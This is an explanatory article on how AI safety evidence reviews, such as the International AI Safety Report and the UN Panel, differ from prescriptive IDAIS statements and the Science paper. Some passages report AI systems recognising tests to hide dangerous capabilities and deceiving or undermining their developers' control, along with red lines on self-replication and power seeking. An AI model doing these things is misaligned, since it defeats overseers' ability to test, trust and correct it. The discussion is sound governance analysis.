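# Descriptive and prescriptive consensus in AI safety: agreeing on the evidence and agreeing on what to do

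## What is the difference between agreeing on the evidence and agreeing on what to do?

*Descriptive consensus* is agreement among experts on what the evidence shows, including where evidence is missing or researchers dispute it, with no advice on what to do. *Prescriptive consensus* is agreement that someone should take a stated action, such as that governments should pass a certain law or that companies should spend a certain share of their budget on a certain purpose. AI safety, the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it, has both. Since 2023, international groups of scientists have published reviews of the evidence that contain no recommendations, and other groups, with some of the same members, have published lists of what governments and companies should do.

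The *International AI Safety Report* is the older of the two main evidence reviews. The British government commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the abilities and dangers of general-purpose AI systems (those, like ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of task) and on how developers try to manage those dangers. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

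UN member states then created their own review body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), through the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They asked its 40 members for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, adapting a phrase used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science. A short first version, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) has announced a comprehensive one for 2027. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) gave the usual reason for not prescribing policy, which is that scientists who prescribe solutions risk their credibility and may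 get caught up in global politics.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have no such rule. Bengio started these meetings in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The scientists who attend, many of them from China and the West, sign a joint statement. The first statement, from a meeting near Oxford, had 19 signatories and appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Unlike contributors to the *International AI Safety Report*, signatories endorse the text as their own view. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that participants in the fifth meeting drafted and signed their statement within three days.

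*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, belongs with these statements. It describes the dangers of future AI systems and then sets out what governments and companies should do about them. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research problems that scientists drew up at two conferences in Singapore in 2025 and 2026, is harder to place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that it is "not a policy document", but it does advise on where research effort should go.

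Bengio contributed to all five documents. Yao, Zhang and Russell founded IDAIS, co-wrote the *Science* paper, sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and served as senior advisers to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Much of the contrast between the documents comes from what each format allows, since with this much overlap it cannot come simply from cautious scientists writing one kind and bold scientists writing the other.

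| Document | Date | Who made it | Who stands behind it | What it may contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | January 2025, February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations | The chair, who has final responsibility; contributors and governments need not share its views | Findings and gaps in the evidence; no specific policy recommendations |
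| UN Panel's Preliminary Report | July 2026 | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | The members, in broad agreement | Findings and scientific disagreements; no policy prescriptions |
| IDAIS statements | Oxford 2023, Beijing and Venice 2024, Shanghai 2025, London 2026 | Scientists and governance experts at each meeting | The signatories, by name | Whatever the participants will sign, demands included |
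| *Science* paper | May 2024 | Bengio and colleagues, 25 authors | The authors | Whatever the authors agree on, demands included |
| Singapore Consensus | 2025, July 2026 | Casper and colleagues, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries in 2026 | The contributors, as individuals | Priorities for technical research; policy research is out of scope |

### From a finding to a recommendation

Evidence alone cannot establish what people should do. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that no number of statements about what is the case entails a statement about what anyone ought to do. A recommendation also requires a goal and, since nearly every action has drawbacks, a judgement that the goal is worth them.

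One finding about testing appears in both sorts of document. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. Some systems can now tell a test from real use, which makes it easier for a dangerous ability to escape notice. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that tests can sometimes show that a system has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the capability may appear in a slightly different setting or after later improvements to the system.

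The Oxford statement recommends that governments require developers of "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones, to undergo independent audits of their information security and of the safety of their models. Deriving this recommendation from the claim that tests can miss dangerous capabilities takes at least five further premises.

1. *Danger*: some of the capabilities that tests miss could do serious harm once people are using the system.
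2. *Remedy*: outside auditors would find some of what the developers' own tests miss.
3. *Goal*: governments ought to prevent that harm.
4. *Cost*: the harm that audits would prevent outweighs the money, the delay and the exposure of trade secrets, and no cheaper measure would do as well.
5. *Compulsion*: developers will not arrange good enough audits unless the law makes them.

Danger, remedy and compulsion are matters of fact that a review of the evidence can examine, though the evidence for them is thinner than for the finding at the start. On remedy, Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 *Report* that experts often expect risk assessment to catch more when it includes independent review. They add that red teams (people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) frequently miss flaws, above all when they have little access or money. This may be why Bengio and colleagues call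 in the *Science* paper for auditors to have on-site access from the start of development, with a view of the model's inner workings and permission to retrain it. On compulsion, the 2026 *Report* has some indirect evidence. Most risk management is still voluntary, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold information and put speed first.

But no experiment could settle the goal or the cost. In this example, hardly anyone disputes the goal, and people seldom write it down. Reasonable people do disagree about the cost. Casper and colleagues call AI auditing an immature field, with open questions about how auditors should define their task, carry it out and report on it. An immature audit takes money and time, and it may reassure people who ought to stay worried. Timing is also a problem. The 2026 *Report* and the UN Panel's report both describe an *evidence dilemma*, in which policymakers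 who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may get it too late. Data can help to estimate how likely each mistake is, but which mistake is worse depends on what one cares about.

The finding that tests are unreliable can also support different measures. The *Science* paper concludes from it that any decision which relies on a system staying below some danger level needs a large safety margin, and that developers should have to prove that their plans keep risks acceptable. Someone who accepts the finding but doesn't trust auditors could support both of those measures and oppose the audits. Signing the Oxford statement therefore means accepting, at least implicitly, the whole chain of premises. The statement is about a page long and doesn't discuss what audits would cost.

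### Five kinds of sentence

Expert documents contain many statements that fall somewhere between a description, such as "tests can miss things," and a recommendation, such as "governments should require audits." It helps to sort these statements by how much a reader commits to by agreeing with them.

A *finding* commits the reader to the least. The 2026 *Report* by Bengio and colleagues states that in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A reader can accept this without having an opinion about what should happen next.

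A *conditional* has the form "to reduce X, Y helps". An example from the same source is that developers can make AI systems more robust by layering several safeguards, an approach known as defence-in-depth. Evidence could still support or refute this claim, and someone with no interest in robust systems could agree with it. But most readers do want robust systems, so for them the claim is close to advice.

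A *research priority* is explicitly advice, though only about what to study. One priority of Casper and colleagues is to develop methods that make openly downloadable models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge in a way that outsiders cannot easily reverse. Calling this a priority involves a value judgement, because money and talent that go to this problem are not available for others. It leaves open what governments should do with the results.

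A *recommendation* is advice to someone to act. According to Tsinghua University's summary, the signatories of the IDAIS London statement want states to recognise the common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse and to commit to coordinated prevention. This advice depends on a goal and a judgement about what is worth giving up to achieve it. But the wording is loose enough that a government could claim to have complied after doing little.

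A demand that specifies who must act and by how much removes that escape. The Oxford signatories called on leading AI developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development on safety, and seven months later the *Science* paper made the same demand of major technology companies and public funders. Anyone with access to a company's accounts and an agreed definition of safety research could check whether it had complied. The number also gives people a new reason to refuse. A scientist might believe that companies should spend far more on safety and still think that one third is arbitrary.

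This order measures commitment to action, not confidence about the facts. The London signatories also forecast that, on current trajectories, people outside government who have minimal technical capacity would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. This forecast belongs with the findings because it contains no advice, but it is a much bolder claim than their call to protect critical infrastructure. A reader could support that call while expecting those capabilities to arrive years later.

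Headings are a poor guide to whether a sentence is descriptive or prescriptive. The London signatories list the protection of critical infrastructure among their "priorities", meaning something for governments to do, whereas the priorities in the Singapore Consensus are problems for researchers. A document is prescriptive if it contains recommendations or demands, however many findings surround them. The *Science* paper is prescriptive, for example, although much of it consists of findings and forecasts.

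### What "consensus" can mean

The word *consensus* appears in the titles or opening pages of most of these documents, and it does not always mean the same thing.

In the strictest sense, consensus means that everyone in the group accepts every point. The IDAIS statements come closest to this because each signatory adopts the whole text. However, the group consists only of the people who signed, so the nineteen names on the Oxford statement don't show whether anyone at the meeting declined to sign.

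More often, "consensus" means broad agreement. The members of the UN Panel describe their report as "a broad consensus", and under their disclaimer no member has to endorse every point. Casper and colleagues likewise collected "points of broad consensus" over several rounds of feedback from conference participants. This kind of consensus is possible even when a member openly dissents. According to Pouget and colleagues, the Irish member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* objected in print that the tone of the 2024 interim edition was excessively negative. The edition was still published, with the objection on record.

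Diplomats use "consensus" even more loosely, to mean the absence of any strong objection. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution that created the UN Panel without a vote. Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), said it was adopted "by consensus" and took this as a sign of broad support. Support may have been broad, but the procedure shows only that no state cared enough to force a vote. A government with doubts about half the text could have let it pass.

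It also matters who agrees. In the abstract of the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues describe their text as a "short consensus paper" but also note a "lack of consensus" about how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them. These statements are consistent because the paper's consensus is among its 25 authors, not across the field.

A group can even reach a descriptive consensus that experts are divided. In the 2026 *Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that economists disagree about how much AI will reduce employment and wages, and an economist on either side can accept that statement. Two people who disagree about whether the law should require audits could likewise agree that they disagree, but their agreement would not be a recommendation.

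## Why does the International AI Safety Report make no recommendations?

The British government ruled out recommendations before the *International AI Safety Report* was written. The report's founding text is the government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement that the chair of the Bletchley summit issued on 2 November 2023, the summit's second day. It announces a review that "will not make policy or regulatory recommendations" but will help to inform domestic and international policymaking.

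The statement also asks the writers to summarise existing research rather than do their own, and to identify research priorities. So the ban on recommendations has never stopped them from suggesting to scientists and funders what needs study, only from advising governments on what to do.

### How the mandate developed

In February 2024 the British government set out rules to put the promise into practice. Its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out principles and procedures for the first edition, requires reports to make no policy recommendations and to be "neutral on policy issues". Neutrality is harder to achieve, because a report without recommendations could still give the evidence for a policy three pages and the evidence against it one line. The rules partly prevent this by requiring reports to state where experts agree and to set out objectively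 where and why they disagree.

Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues published the interim edition, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. The British technology trade association techUK (2024) described it as an overview of current understanding rather than a set of confident conclusions, since scientists did not yet agree on much. The first full edition followed in January 2025, a shorter update on AI capabilities in October 2025, and the second full edition in February 2026.

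The wording of the limit changed slightly over time. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, states that the first full edition "does not recommend specific policies", and Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same phrase in the 2026 edition. The word "specific" is in neither the 2023 statement nor the 2024 rules, and it leaves room for general recommendations, such as that governments should prepare for several possible futures. It is unclear whether anyone intended the change, because the UK government continued to describe the 2025 edition as making no policy recommendations at all.

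### Who controls the text

Under the 2024 rules, Bengio as Chair chose the writers, set the scope and had the final say on wording. He used this authority in January 2025 to add a note about test results for OpenAI's o3 model, which came out after the writers had finished work on 5 December 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 arrangement in slightly more collective terms, saying that the writing team, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion over" the report's content.

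Discretion here mostly means freedom from the British government, which owns the copyright and supplies part of the secretariat, the office that runs the process. In the 2025 foreword, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the government agreed to complete independence for the scientists. Some influence was still possible because, under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collected the government nominees' comments and coordinated the edits. But the secretariat could only advise the Chair, and the rules do not provide for a minister to approve the text.

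Outside specialists reviewed early drafts of the 2026 edition. A combined draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel of nominees from governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and much of the text is about their products. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate", so the final decision was theirs. The 2024 rules did not require anyone to publish the comments, so an outsider cannot easily check how often the writers accepted those from a government or a company.

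Bengio and colleagues describe the role of government nominees more explicitly in 2026 than before. The Expert Advisory Panel, on which the nominees sit, "provided technical feedback only", and neither it nor the Report endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. This seems to mean that a nominee may object that a figure is out of date or that a study is too weak to support a claim, but not that a finding is awkward for their government. In practice, a nominee could present a political objection as a technical one, so the Chair's final say matters.

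The 2024 rules also required the Chair and secretariat to seek consensus when nominees disagreed. If that failed, the Chair decided, and any member who still disagreed could have their dissent noted in a footnote or appendix. The Irish member's objection to the tone of the interim edition was a dissent of this kind. The UK government nevertheless says the panel had "overseen" the interim edition, which is a larger role than its own rules gave the nominees.

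The disclaimer separates the text from the people who worked on it. The 2025 edition says the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any supporting government. Read literally, this means that Bengio, the Chair, had ultimate responsibility for a report that did not represent his views. The 2026 edition more sensibly says that it "does not necessarily represent" those views. Under either wording, no one can quote the Report as the opinion of Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to both editions, or of China, which nominated a panel member for both.

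This makes it much easier to take part, because a scientist who doubts one chapter can still help with the others. In the 2025 edition, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A long list of contributors, over 100 in 2026, is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. It no longer has chapters on market concentration or the gap between countries in AI research, as the 2025 edition did. Bengio explains in the foreword that careful analysis is especially useful at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and that the UN Panel could take up the broader questions.

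Neither reason involves avoiding advice. The cut may still have made neutrality easier, because disputes over copyright or market power are largely about who deserves what, and it is hard to describe them without seeming to take a side. But that could only partly explain the cut, since the 2026 edition kept its chapter on jobs.

### What a nominating country has agreed to

The people involved have described the governments' original decision in different ways. The 2023 statement records that the countries at Bletchley "agreed to support the development" of the review. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament says they "welcomed" a British initiative. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, Bengio traces his mandate to a "resolution" by 30 countries, and his foreword to the 2026 edition mentions a "mandate by world leaders". The two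 weaker descriptions fit the founding text better, because it contains no promise by any country to accept the findings or act on them.

A country that nominates someone to the Expert Advisory Panel agrees only to send a person who will comment on drafts. It does not approve the text and cannot veto it. According to the list of members on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, the panel will "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", but that duty falls on the nominees, and their governments have not agreed to act on the findings.

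In July 2025 the nominees included government officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI and a deputy general counsel from the US Department of Commerce, as well as professors from Brazil and China. Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone. An official presumably knows the government's position better than a professor does and has more reason to defend it, but the rules give both the same role. A country that nominates someone one year may not do so the next. The 2026 edition does not name the United States among the nominating countries, although its list begins with "including" and so may be incomplete.

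The foreword is the one place in the document where governments can state their own views. In the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, writes that responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power and data are essential. This is a policy position, signed by the minister and separate from the chapters the scientists wrote.

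### The UN Panel's version of the rule

The UN Panel works under the same kind of limit but has a different structure, including how its members are chosen. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and propose 40 people for the Assembly to appoint to three-year terms. Members serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and throughout their terms. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The 40 members come from 37 countries.

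The Panel's members are not there to speak for governments, so it has no equivalent of the Expert Advisory Panel. The *FAQ* states that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an Advisory Council that could amend the wording of reports by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final text "to encourage political buy-in". States might have felt more bound by the findings under that plan, but they would also have had more reason to fight over the wording. The Assembly's resolution contains no such council.

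No one on the Panel has the final say that Bengio has over the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, who chairs the Panel jointly with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, explained its process to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, seven working groups wrote the drafts, and every member could read all of them and attend any meeting. At the end, each member could look over the whole report and sign off or refuse. Nobody refused, but a refusal would have gone on record at the end of the report without blocking it, so that "no one can actually veto" what most members think.

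The Assembly appointed the members in February, and Ressa says they wrote the *Preliminary Report* in about a month and a half. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts. The *Preliminary Report* therefore seems to have had less outside review than the *International AI Safety Report* gets.

In the disclaimer, the members of the United Nations Panel affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" is probably a mistake for "unanimous". The wording comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in 2024 by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. That body's job was to advise on policy, and its members used the same phrase to affirm their agreement with its "findings and recommendations". The Panel kept the sentence, including the apparent mistake, but removed "and recommendations".

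Military AI is outside the Panel's remit, and this limit became tighter as the UN General Assembly resolution was drafted. The second revision only mentioned that an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact, dealt with the non-military domain. The third made the resolution itself "focus" on that domain. The fourth, in July 2025, applied the limit to "the activities of the Panel", and the Assembly adopted that wording.

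The members accordingly left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse of AI. States had excluded these subjects before the Panel existed, so their absence from the *Preliminary Report* is not a sign that the evidence is thin or the danger small. At the June meeting, Russia's representative reminded the co-chairs that the work should concern "purely" non-military uses.

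States cannot edit the Panel's findings, but through the Assembly they have some power over its future. The Assembly's resolution provides that it may decide at a 2027 review whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. The resolution also encourages states, companies and foundations to support the Panel with voluntary contributions, which must be public.

### Bengio's reason for the rule

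The co-chairs had to defend the rule several times when they presented the *Preliminary Report* to the press on 1 July 2026. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera English asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The question was topical because the US government had recently forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and let them return only the night before. Ressa conceded that the lack of a recommendation might "sound like a cop-out", but she said the report was designed to be policy-relevant and not policy-prescriptive, and "that's why it is usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

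Bengio then gave his own reason. If the Panel made policy recommendations, he said, "our work would become very politicized", and this would "pollute our ability" to provide scientific evidence. These quotations come from the United Nations transcript of the briefing, an unofficial record produced by speech-recognition software. The transcript garbles several names, including Bengio's, but this passage is clear. It also matches what he had told the General Assembly on 19 June, that a panel making recommendations "would be very quickly politicized" and would find it hard to stick to the facts.

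Recommendations could do this damage in two ways. A government that dislikes a recommendation may attack the findings beneath it or pressure the people who wrote them. Members who already know which policy they want may also judge the evidence for it too favorably. Bengio seems to have had both in mind. In June he spoke of the need to "remove bias", and in July he told reporters that truth and preferences are "two different kinds of objects" and that truth gets distorted when they mix.

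His example was the political wrangling over the summaries of the UN's climate panel, and he said that people who had seen it had advised the AI panel to keep science and policy apart. The example is awkward because the climate panel does not prescribe policy either. The wrangling arises because governments must approve its summaries line by line. That is a good reason to keep governments away from the text, as both AI reviews do, but a weaker reason to leave out recommendations, since a panel could in principle publish its own without showing them to governments first.

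The rule hasn't kept the Panel out of politics either. The United States objected when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, before they had written anything. Inquirer Plus quotes the US representative, Lovelace, as saying that the US would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the administration was concerned about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The rule does let the Panel's defenders reply that a body that only describes evidence has no authority over anyone, which would be harder to argue if the Panel told the US how to license AI models.

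It is also unclear how many states wanted the rule. They had adopted the resolution without a vote, but at the June meeting they did not seem to agree on what it meant. Switzerland's representative said that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's role. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". China separately asked for the same. India aligned itself with Uruguay's statement but then urged the Panel to avoid "policy prescription".

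The European Union accepted the rule and asked how the Panel would convey, without overstepping its mandate, that findings clearly point towards a needed response from governments. Bengio answered that the members had kept this limit in mind throughout their work, but he did not explain how they would handle such a case. If a finding makes only one response reasonable, stating it plainly comes close to recommending that response, and softening it to avoid this would distort the evidence, which the rule is supposed to prevent.

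### A shared picture before collective action

Ressa has a different argument for the rule, drawn from her career. She is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and has spent years reporting on disinformation in the Philippines, where she was also a target of it. At the July briefing she said that technology "has torn us apart in different realities" and that she hoped the report would bring the UN's members "to the same reality". In June she had told the General Assembly that without agreement on facts it would lose on every other problem too, including climate.

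The argument runs roughly as follows. Many of AI's dangers cross borders, so governments can manage them only together. Governments will not accept costly limits on their own companies unless they believe the danger is real, and they will not trust one another's proposals if they suspect others have invented the danger to gain an advantage. If scientists from every region describe the evidence, and every government receives that description on the same day, governments have a shared starting point. If the same document also argued for a policy, governments that disliked the policy would have a motive to reject its account of the evidence.

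An independent account of AI is useful to poorer countries that have no experts to test the most advanced models, whether or not it contains advice. Morocco's representative told the June meeting that governments had so far got their knowledge of AI from the companies creating it. Countries without their own experts have few other sources.

The Panel's experience supports part of the argument. Ressa reported that differences between nations were not the hardest part of the work, and that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". This is one co-chair's account of her own committee, and it shows that scientists can agree across borders, which is easier than getting their governments to agree. She also called the agreed result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because in a group of 40 the most contested findings need the most evidence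 and negotiation.

A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the climate panel was also describing the science thirty years ago, and "it didn't work". Bengio replied that the UN had created a second body for the political part. This is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of states that the Assembly set up in the same resolution and at which the Panel presents its report. But the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body either, so states are supposed to discuss policy there, but there is little assurance that they will adopt any.

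The evidence dilemma is a further difficulty. Proof tends to arrive late, so if governments had to share a complete picture before acting, they would always act too late. Neither co-chair thinks governments should wait for one, and Bengio told the Assembly that they would sometimes have to decide under uncertainty, guided by the size of the stakes. Both co-chairs think the shared picture has to include what nobody knows yet, which is a more modest and achievable aim than getting everyone to agree on the facts.

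On the day of the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave advice that the report did not. In remarks that the United Nations (2026) published, he drew "a single lesson" from the report, that governments and people would have less say the longer AI advanced without shared rules. He told governments, "Do not wait." He then left the briefing before the co-chairs spoke, out of respect, he said, for the Panel's independence. The co-chairs published a personal message separately from the report. Bengio told the reporters that many scientists are active in policy debates outside the UN, as are he and Ressa.

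## What do the IDAIS statements and the Science paper ask for?

In the IDAIS statements and the *Science* paper, Bengio and several of his colleagues give the kind of advice that the evidence reviews exclude. Each of the five IDAIS meetings, held between October 2023 and April 2026, ended with a signed statement. The *Science* paper, published in May 2024 between the second and third meetings, makes some of the same demands and argues for them much more fully.

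### Oxford, 2023

The first meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. Tsinghua AIR, the institute for AI industry research that Zhang founded, reports that more than 20 scientists and governance experts attended and that only some of them signed. The others may have disagreed with the text, or their employers may not have let them sign.

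The factual part of the statement is one paragraph. In it, the signatories say that people can easily get around models' safety filters. The most advanced models already write convincing misinformation and may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. Future systems might escape human control, and even systems that do what their designers intend could weaken existing institutions. The signatories conclude that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, meaning a risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They cite no studies, so a reader who doubts a premise can rely only on their reputations.

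Their demands go well beyond audits and the one-third share of research spending. In the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published, they ask governments to require registration from anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above some level of capability, including open-source copies. They also want governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents, and developers to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions may be the cleverest of these demands, because a regulator can compare them with what happens, and a developer whose predictions fail has shown that it does not understand its own system.

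The signatories also want governments to define "red lines" that no AI system may cross. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The statement does not specify any red lines. Shutting down every copy would be close to impossible for a model that anyone can download, and the London signatories later described such releases as irreversible.

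In the press release that accompanied the statement, Russell said that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The joint text is milder. The signatories write that developers should satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross the red lines, but they do not say what happens to a developer who fails.

### Beijing, 2024

At the second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, the participants agreed on the missing red lines. They discussed the technical and regulatory questions and agreed on a statement on the first day, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. According to FAR AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the company heads included Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which is the organisers'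 own impression and not a commitment. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the statement, so it has some support among the people whose work it would restrict.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". It compares the situation with the Cold War, when cooperation between scientists and governments helped to avert nuclear war. It then lists five red lines, which it calls non-exhaustive.

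1. *Autonomous replication or improvement*: no system should be able to copy itself, improve itself or create an equally able successor unless humans explicitly approve and help.
2. *Power seeking*: no system should act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
3. *Assisting weapon development*: no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
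4. *Cyberattacks*: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. *Deception*: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern a system's capabilities, so regulators could in principle test for them before release. The line on power seeking concerns a system's behavior, and a regulator might discover a violation only after it has happened. Enforcing the other lines depends on the one on deception, because a system that can fool its testers could pass every other test.

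Words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are open to dispute. The signatories seem aware of this, since they ask for methods to make the lines measurable before there is a meaningful risk that a system crosses them.

Enforcement would begin within each country. Governments would register models and training runs (the computations that create a model) above certain thresholds, and national regulators would adopt matching requirements. An international audit would then check whether a country's rules met the global standard, and only countries that passed would have access to global markets. This would give a government that cares little about AI safety a commercial reason to regulate. It would work only if the countries with the largest markets joined, so in practice the United States and China would have to agree on a standard first.

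Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems will not cross the lines. In 2024 only the tests were available for the largest models. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *Science* paper two months later that researchers could so far examine such models only by trial and error.

### Venice, 2024

The Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS and takes no money from AI companies, hosted the third meeting in Venice in September 2024 with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. IT-Online reports that the participants concentrated on how to enforce the Beijing red lines. The statement came out of the first day's discussions. Policymakers and other experts, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, joined on the second day, when the scientists presented it to them. Robinson signed it, so at least one signatory seems not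 to have taken part in the discussions behind it.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) opens with the claim that experts agree AI systems that match and surpass human intelligence are likely within decades, and that many expect them imminently. The signatories add that nobody has yet developed the science needed to control such systems. They then make three proposals.

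The first is for *emergency preparedness agreements and institutions*. An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and see that each country adopted a minimum set of measures, such as model registration, incident reporting and "tripwires" (warning signs that trigger an agreed response). States would also prepare a joint plan for severe accidents.

Under the *safety assurance framework*, governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below them would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a *safety case*, which the signatories define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer continued training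 or released the model. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut a model down if someone used it outside the conditions that the safety case covered.

The remaining proposal is for *independent global AI safety and verification research*. International funds would pay for methods that let a government check the claims of a developer or another government without seeing commercial or military secrets. The methods might include audits, software that records how a model was trained, and mechanisms built into AI chips. A treaty on AI would be hard to negotiate without such methods, since each side would suspect the other of cheating.

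The wording is more cautious than in Oxford or Beijing. The statement says states "should consider" setting up the three processes, and it replaces the demand for one third of research budgets with a call for funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. But its long-term goal, an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks, is more ambitious than anything in the Oxford text.

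Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the statement was relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might come about. The complaint is fair, because the signatories mention loss of control and malicious use without explaining either, and refer readers to the Beijing text for the red lines. The statement gives readers who weren't already worried little reason to change their minds.

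### Shanghai, 2025

The Shanghai statement is mostly about that missing evidence. It came from the fourth meeting, which ran from 22 to 25 July 2025 and ended the day before the World AI Conference opened in the same city. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models, co-hosted the meeting, and some of its researchers signed the statement. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter, the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Yao, as well as a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun and Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Concordia AI's chief executive also signed.

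The statement's central premise is that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to keep them safe and under control. The statement supports this with examples and case studies. Concordia AI points out that earlier IDAIS statements placed the risks largely in the future.

"Capability" and "propensity" are separate claims, since a system might be able to deceive its developers but never do so. Propensity is harder to establish because, in 2025, many of the published examples came from experiments in which researchers had given a system a reason to deceive. Such experiments show that deception can occur, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use.

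The signatories want governments to require safety assurance from developers, including testing before release, red-teaming, and monitoring afterwards. They also want verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Finally, they want research on AI that is "safe by design", with safety built into a system from the start.

The first two calls largely restate the Beijing and Venice statements. The call for safe design departs further from them, because the participants are in effect admitting that testing and monitoring might not be enough for systems that can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. As in Beijing, the participants then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

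### London, 2026

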